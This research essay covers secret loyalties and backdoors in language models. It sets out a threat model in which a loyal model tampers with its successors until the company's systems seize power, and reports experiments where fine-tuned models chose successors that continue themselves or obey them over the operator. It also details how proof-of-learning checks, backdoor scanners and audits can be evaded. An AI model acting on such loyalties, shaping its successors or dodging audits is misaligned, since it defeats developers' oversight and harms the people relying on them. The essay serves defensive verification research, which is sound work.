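A model that tried to pass on a trait could correct a weak copy. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argued in 2025 that a secret loyalty could pass through successive AI systems in this way. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a secret loyalty as an undisclosed tendency to advance a particular actor's interests, which someone has intentionally given a model. Forethought, a research organisation, sets out how one might spread in *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026):

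1. An attacker gives a model a hidden aim, which is to serve one person and to pass the same loyalty on to other powerful models.
2. AI systems come to do nearly all of a company's AI research.
3. The loyal model tampers with the development of its successors so that they share its loyalty.
4. All the company's most advanced systems end up with that loyalty, and they seize power.

This is much closer to Thompson's compiler than subliminal learning is, because copying is part of the aim, as it was part of the code Thompson added. It also wouldn't depend on fixed patterns, as his compiler did, because a sufficiently capable model could look at how its successor is being built and adapt.

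The argument depends heavily on step 2. Forethought thinks such attacks could become catastrophic only once AI systems match human experts at AI research, and it describes its analysis as rough. In January 2026 it also thought that testers could probably detect a secret loyalty just by putting questions to a model. That may have been too optimistic for narrow loyalties. In May, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reported planting a narrow loyalty in small open models and found that such tests could miss it. But favouring somebody in particular circumstances is far short of being able to secretly redirect a company's research.

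### What could break the chain

A change of architecture, meaning the network's basic design, is a strong reason to doubt that a trait would pass to the next model by accident. Number lists carry traits poorly between different base models, and models with different architectures cannot share a starting point. The change is a weaker reason to doubt deliberate copying, because a model could write ordinary text or training code for its successor, and that method would not depend on the two having similar weights.

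Developers also mix a model's outputs with much other data, which might dilute a trait. Dubiński and colleagues did not test this. They note that real training sets are larger and more varied than theirs but may also contain text related to the trait, which could strengthen the transfer. Souly and colleagues' experiments give a reason not to rely on dilution alone, because 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every model size they tried. However, those documents showed the trigger and payload openly, and number lists may not behave the same way.

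Human review would be a good defence if people read enough of the work. Anthropic expects review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. 凤凰网 reports that the company's monitoring flags about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further checks, and that about 50 of these go to a person. Another system screens each action before an agent carries it out, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 actions.

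Anthropic now uses an automated Claude reviewer to read proposed changes to its code. The company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Those bugs were presumably accidental. If the Claude that writes a training script had a hidden loyalty, the Claude that reviews the script might share that loyalty and approve it. Approval from another company's model would be better evidence that the script is safe, just as an unrelated trusted compiler provides better evidence in diverse double-compiling.

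The strongest objection at present seems to be that accidental transfer and deliberate copying have different limits, so evidence for one doesn't carry over to the other. Subliminal learning needs no intention or special skill, but it fades and mostly stays within one base model. Deliberate copying could get past both limits, but it would require a model that has the goal of passing on the trait, can identify the trait, and can train it into a new model without being detected.

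### Models that choose what their successor will be like

There appears to be no published case of a model deliberately altering its successor without being told to. The framework in *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) includes "successor system manipulation" among the behaviours to test for, which does not mean that anyone has observed it.

Hao and Ho came closest to measuring whether models would choose to pass a hidden trait to a successor. They fine-tuned five open models on statements about what the word "I" refers to, such as the model's weights, its goal or its whole family of versions. The statements contained no preferences or plans. The researchers then described a situation in which the model had developed its own successor and had to choose the successor's configuration.

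| What the model had learned that "I" means | Makes the successor its continuation | Makes the successor follow the operator |
|---|---|---|
| No such training | 4% | 96% |
| Its weights | 11% | 85% |
| Its model family | 48% | 43% |
| Its goal | 44% | 46% |
| Its preferences | 43% | 41% |

In the remaining answers, the model chose a successor that would obey it over the operator. The pattern makes sense, because a new model has different weights but can belong to the same family or pursue the same goal. It suggests that a model's preference for continuing itself can follow from an innocent-looking description of what it is. But the models only picked from a list of options in an imaginary situation, with no tools and no successor to change. Models without the extra training nearly always left the successor to the operator.

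*RSI Control* (2026) instead tests whether a model can pass on a trait. In one test, researchers instruct a model to give its successor the aim of giving the model after it a conspicuously enthusiastic personality. The successor itself must sound as neutral as before in its ordinary work. Such a trait would act when the next model is being built, though its payload here is harmless. Because the researchers supply the aim, even complete success would show only that a model can do this when told to.

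## Checking a trained model against the record of its training

A trained model has something like source code: the recorded data, training code, settings and random seed. The software that turns these into weights, from the machine-learning library down to the routines on the graphics processors (GPUs), does the compiler's job. Diverse double-compiling (DDC) would then go like this:

1. Build the training software with a trusted compiler, or write an independent version of it.
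2. Use it to train a model from the recorded data, code, settings and seed.
3. Compare the new weights with the suspect weights, bit for bit.

The first step is an ordinary compiler problem, and the second mostly takes money. The third normally fails even when everyone has been honest. Wheeler's proof that an honest compiler passes DDC assumes that the parent's source is portable and deterministic, and training code rarely is. Training code sums thousands of numbers without fixing the order, and different types of GPU add them in different orders. The results differ in the last digits, and the difference accumulates over later training steps.

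Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, measured how much a model's final weights vary when its training is repeated. They trained a small image classifier twice from the same starting weights, with the same examples in the same order. After one step the difference was negligible. By the end, the two sets of weights were about 96 percent as far apart as those of two models trained from different random starting weights. Turning on the software's deterministic mode reduced that figure only to 57 percent.

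### What testing the behaviour can find

A tester could compare the two models' answers instead of their weights. But honest retraining also changes some answers, so a difference alone doesn't prove tampering, and the comparison covers only the inputs tried.

If a fraction *q* of inputs triggers a backdoor, *N* random tests include at least one trigger with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*. Here are two cases, the 72-bit key from the Multics trap door and a phrase that occurs in one prompt out of 10,000:

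| Trigger | *q* | Random tests | Chance of hitting the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72-bit key | 2.1 × 10⁻²² | A billion a second for a year | About 1 in 150,000 |
| Common phrase | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 63% |
| Common phrase | 0.0001 | 30,000 | 95% |

If a trigger occurs in a small fraction *q* of inputs, it takes about 3/*q* tests to have a 95 percent chance of hitting it at least once. So a million tests without a hit suggest only that the trigger occurs in fewer than about three inputs per million. That rarity matters little to an attacker, who knows the trigger and can use it every time.

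The calculation that makes the phrase look easy to find holds only if the test prompts resemble the ones people send and the tester recognises the payload. If the payload is slightly insecure code and a reviewer notices it one time in ten, the tester needs ten times as many prompts.

Backdoors can also be less precise than their makers intended. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also set off the harmful behaviour, which increases *q*. A careful attacker can prevent this through training. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes a backdoor that needs two phrases, one in the developer's standing instructions and one in the user's message. Its makers train the model to ignore either phrase alone. If each phrase occurs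 independently in one prompt out of 10,000, both occur in one out of 100 million.

### Replaying training within a tolerance

Because small differences grow over a long run, Jia and colleagues proposed checking training in short segments. The trainer regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights, and records which examples the model trained on between checkpoints. A verifier loads a checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next one, and accepts the segment if the resulting weights are close enough to the saved ones. To save work, the verifier checks only the segments that changed the weights most.

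A malicious trainer can alter the model while keeping every segment within the tolerance. The verifier restarts each segment from weights that the trainer supplied, so it misses the error that accumulates across segments. If the trainer pushes the weights in one direction by 90 percent of the permitted error in each of 1,000 segments, every segment passes, but the final weights have moved 900 times the permitted error.

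*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) was the first published attack. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Fang, Jia and colleagues found that this attack worked only if the attacker could choose the spacing between checkpoints, which the verifier should set. They then built attacks that took less computation and did not need that control. They also showed that if a verifier checks only the segments with the largest changes, an attacker can choose which segments get checked. Several of them had worked on the original proposal, and they concluded that nobody could make proof-of-learning provably robust without a better theory of how training behaves.

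The tolerance also means that a verifier can't be sure which data the trainer used. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) shows that a trainer can replace some examples in the log with others that produce almost the same change in the weights. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) makes such cheating harder. The trainer commits to a random seed in advance, and the verifier checks whether the model temporarily fits recent examples unusually well, as it should if it has just trained on them. These checks caught every attack on proof-of-learning then known, but they are statistical, and 250 poisoned documents among millions produce a very small signal.

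### Replaying training exactly

The tolerance becomes unnecessary if two machines can produce identical weights. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, list what prevents this besides the order of additions:

- Some processors calculate *a* × *b* + *c* with one rounding and others with two. With three-digit numbers, 1.01 × 1.01 is 1.0201, which rounds to 1.02. Subtracting 1.02 then gives 0, while a processor that rounds only at the end gets 0.0001.
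- Some processors treat extremely small numbers as zero.
- The same random seed produces different numbers on different hardware.
- Changing the number of GPUs can change the order of the training examples.

A library's deterministic mode usually handles these on only one kind of machine. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes that the guarantee in PyTorch, a widely used library, covers only one release on one platform. It also describes the training software for DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese model, as deterministic from end to end, so repeatability is possible at that scale on a developer's own machines, though an outside auditor will often have different ones.

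*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) has the trainer calculate with extra digits and round the results. This removes most differences between GPUs, but not all. For example, if one GPU gets 2.4999 and another gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded each value near such a boundary, and the auditor rounds the same way. In the paper's tests, the auditor had to correct about 20 to 25 values per step. A dishonest trainer could choose these roundings to its advantage, but it could only produce models that correct training might have produced, which is not enough to plant a chosen backdoor.

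If the final weights differ, the trainer and auditor compare hashes of the checkpoint halfway through training. They then do the same within whichever half contains the first difference, and repeat this until they reach a single segment. With a million checkpoints, this takes 20 comparisons, and a judge needs to rerun only that segment.

Donaghy and colleagues work at Gensyn, which is building a network for decentralised machine learning. They trained a language model, Open-1B, so that anyone can replay any of its 80,957 training steps on a different type of processor. Their library, RepOps, which *Verde* (2025) introduced, performs every operation in a fixed order. The run took 27.8 days on 48 GPUs, so repeating it on one of them would take more than three and a half years. Gensyn therefore publishes a checkpoint every 100 steps and divides the steps among many volunteers.

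In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) avoid fixing the order of additions by training with 4-bit numbers. These are so simple that an ordinary GPU can usually add up their products without rounding, so the order doesn't affect the result. Their software checks whether each result was free of rounding and recalculates the others exactly. They repeated 200 steps of training bit for bit on AMD and NVIDIA hardware.

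| Work | Largest model | What others can repeat | Training time compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | ResNet-50, 23 million weights | Segments, within a tolerance | Little more, but it has to save checkpoints |
| Srivastava and colleagues | GPT-2, 117 million | A fine-tuning run, exactly | 1.2 to 1.4 times |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Open-1B, 1.6 billion | Any step of a complete run, exactly | 5.2 to 6.8 times |
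| Rhyner and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, 8 billion | 200 steps, exactly | 1.1 to 1.6 times, on models of 8 to 14 billion at larger input sizes |

Another approach is to leave the GPU's calculations unchanged and reproduce them on other hardware. *Hawkeye* (2026) reproduces an NVIDIA GPU's matrix multiplications exactly on a CPU, provided the auditor knows which GPU the trainer used.

### Checking only some of the steps

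A customer who pays another company to fine-tune a model may not want to repeat all the work to check it. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) has the company seal its records with hashes before anyone randomly picks the steps to check, so the company can't prepare only those steps. Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 fine-tuning steps exactly on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. *SciCheck* (2026) also has the records sealed before the random choice, which can be based on a public ledger's next block, for instance.

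Random checks often miss rare tampering. If an auditor picks 10 steps out of 200, the chance of picking at least one bad step is 5 percent when one step is bad, 23 percent when five are, and 41 percent when ten are. Xia and colleagues tried to improve on this by concentrating on steps that looked unusual in the company's own records. These included 9 of 15 steps with an altered learning rate, but only 1 of 15 steps in which the trainer had skipped the update. In audits planned around these proportions, the method cut the time by 49 and 67 percent for two altered learning rates but increased it by 38 percent for skipped updates.

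Suppose a trainer tries to plant a backdoor by secretly adding 250 poisoned documents to a training run the size of Open-1B's, each in a different step. Auditors who replay a random 1 percent of the steps have about a 92 percent chance of replaying at least one altered step. If the trainer puts all 250 documents in one step, the chance falls to 1 percent, but training on them all at once might not create the backdoor.

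Cryptographic proofs can cover every step without revealing the data to the auditor, but they take a lot of computing. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that a trainer carried out each update on the committed data and weights. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), producing a proof took about 17 seconds per step when only a small set of added weights was trained, and checking the final proof took less than a fifth of a second. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models with up to 13 billion weights, but it estimates the computation needed by adding up measurements of separate operations and does not prove a complete training run.

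### What a successful replay proves

If auditors replay every step and get the recorded weights each time, the weights came from the declared data, code and seed. This rules out a later edit to the weights, secret extra documents and a change to the loss calculation that is missing from the published code. Replay also makes it harder for a trainer to choose the random numbers maliciously, as in the undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues. Open-1B's random numbers all come from the seed 42, which leaves little room to choose them.

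A replay doesn't detect poison in the declared data. If 250 of Open-1B's 332 million documents contained a trigger and a payload, every auditor would train on them and reproduce the backdoor exactly. Xia and colleagues say their method isn't meant to catch harmful data that the trainer declared in advance. Donaghy and colleagues also say that their audit doesn't remove biases from a model. If somebody later finds a bad document, though, the record shows which training steps used it.

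DDC doesn't detect malicious source either, but people can review a compiler's source, whereas nobody can read 332 million documents.

Exact replay also has the weakness of a thousand rebuilds with one compiler, which can all reproduce the same backdoor. Open-1B's auditors use different processors, but they all rely on RepOps, which Gensyn calls proprietary. If an altered compiler had put a backdoor into that library, every replay could include the backdoor and still match. To get the benefit of DDC, somebody would have to write a second library that gives the same bits. Rhyner and colleagues' approach should make this easier, since a correctly rounded exact sum has only one possible value.

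### Signed records and open models

Some publishers offer a much weaker guarantee, a digital signature. *Sentry* (2025) describes how the publisher of a model or dataset signs a hash of the file and a public log records the signature. According to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), NVIDIA signs all the models it publishes in its own catalogue. A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the file since the publisher signed it, but a publisher can unknowingly sign a backdoored model. Quantizing a signed model changes the file, so the signature no longer covers what the user runs.

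*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) proposes a chain of signed records that runs from the data through training to deployment, with special hardware to protect the records from tampering. This would help investigators find out who changed what. However, *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) says that there is still no efficient way to tie a signed record of the training data cryptographically to the resulting model. Until there is, anyone checking that a model came from the recorded data has to trust whoever ran the training, or that person's hardware.

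Fully open models such as OLMo, Apertus, Marin and Pythia come with their data and training recipes, so somebody with enough money could retrain one. Because the new weights would differ slightly, comparing them with the original's couldn't show whether the original was clean. But if the training software was clean, the new model would be free of any backdoor that was absent from the data and code. Draper's 1984 proposal for compilers could likewise remove a trap door without showing whether there had been one.

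### Searching the weights for a trigger

Without a record of training, a user can only examine the model itself. Several scanners look for the more common kinds of backdoor.

*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) describes BAIT, which searches for the payload. It assumes that a backdoored model will write out the attacker's whole sentence once it has the first token, even without the trigger. So it tries every token in the vocabulary after several ordinary prompts and looks for one that always leads to the same continuation. This suits the TrojAI tests, where both the trigger and the payload were random sentences, but it is of little use if the payload is different every time.

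Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner relies on the fact that models tend to memorise their training examples. It has a model generate text freely, looks for recurring fragments, and tests which of them disturb the model's output and internal attention as a trigger would. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. When the payload was insecure code, the scanner found a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models.

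Thirteen clean models are too few to show that a scanner rarely raises false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged 5 percent of clean models would pass all 13 about half the time. If that scanner caught 88 percent of backdoored models, and one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, fewer than 2 percent of its alarms would be correct. In the TrojAI tests, by contrast, about half the models had backdoors.

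The scanners do much worse when the trigger isn't a fixed string. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) ran a publicly released scanner on 18 models whose poisoned behaviour appeared whenever someone asked about a certain kind of task. The scanner flagged none of them, although the text it extracted from all 18 contained fragments of the biased content. Its median score was lower for the poisoned models than for clean ones. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that one wouldn't have triggered it.

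A determined attacker would have good reason to choose triggers like these, because they are at least as easy to plant as a random phrase and people may set them off in ordinary conversation without noticing anything odd about what they typed.

### Probes and audits

A probe is a small classifier that reads a network's internal values instead of its answers. For *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers planted triggers that made models with 1 and 8 billion weights switch from English to French or German. They split the models' internal values into features, some of which distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But the researchers already had prompts with the trigger, which a user who suspects a downloaded model does not have. Features that detected the trigger also did not necessarily control the behaviour, so switching them off might not stop it. An attacker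 who knows about a probe can train the backdoor to avoid it.

Auditors look for hidden behaviour without assuming that it has a trigger. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 models with planted behaviours and had an AI agent investigate them with different tools. The best tools used other models to write a wide variety of prompts. The agent did better on models that had learned their behaviour from made-up documents than on those that had learned it from examples. Training the models not to confess made the audit harder still, and is closer to what a determined attacker would do than planting a random trigger phrase.

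Even planted behaviours can be unreliable. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) first checked whether 13 of these models showed their planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model. Only seven did, and the paper's method, which fine-tunes a limited number of weights to bring out hidden behaviour, worked on all seven. But the selection excluded models whose behaviour was rare or faint, which an attacker might prefer.

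*ToxScreen* (2026) sets a task that is more realistic in another way, because investigators must recover a trigger without a clean version of the same model for comparison. Users who download a model usually don't have one.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A developer could try to remove backdoors from every model as a precaution, but some methods require knowing the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), for example, assumes that the defender can add the trigger to any prompt and observe the result.

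*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes using a dummy backdoor to remove unknown ones, on the theory that they share internal mechanisms. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) pursues the similar idea that making a model unlearn one backdoor might also weaken undiscovered triggers. *Lethe* (2025) tries to dilute what the model learned from the attacker with clean knowledge. In latent adversarial training, developers train a model to behave well even when they disturb its internal values. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that a targeted form of latent adversarial training improved backdoor removal in the tested models without knowledge of the trigger.

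Similar backdoors are probably more likely to share a mechanism. A dummy backdoor triggered by a few odd words may have much in common with another of that kind, but less with one triggered by a topic or a style of writing. *Sleeper Agents* also gives a reason for caution, because it found that training a model against the wrong triggers sometimes taught it to respond only to the exact trigger.

Researchers can tell whether a removal method has worked because they planted the backdoor themselves and can try its trigger afterwards. A company that uses the method on a downloaded model doesn't know what trigger to try, so it can't tell whether it has removed a backdoor or missed it.
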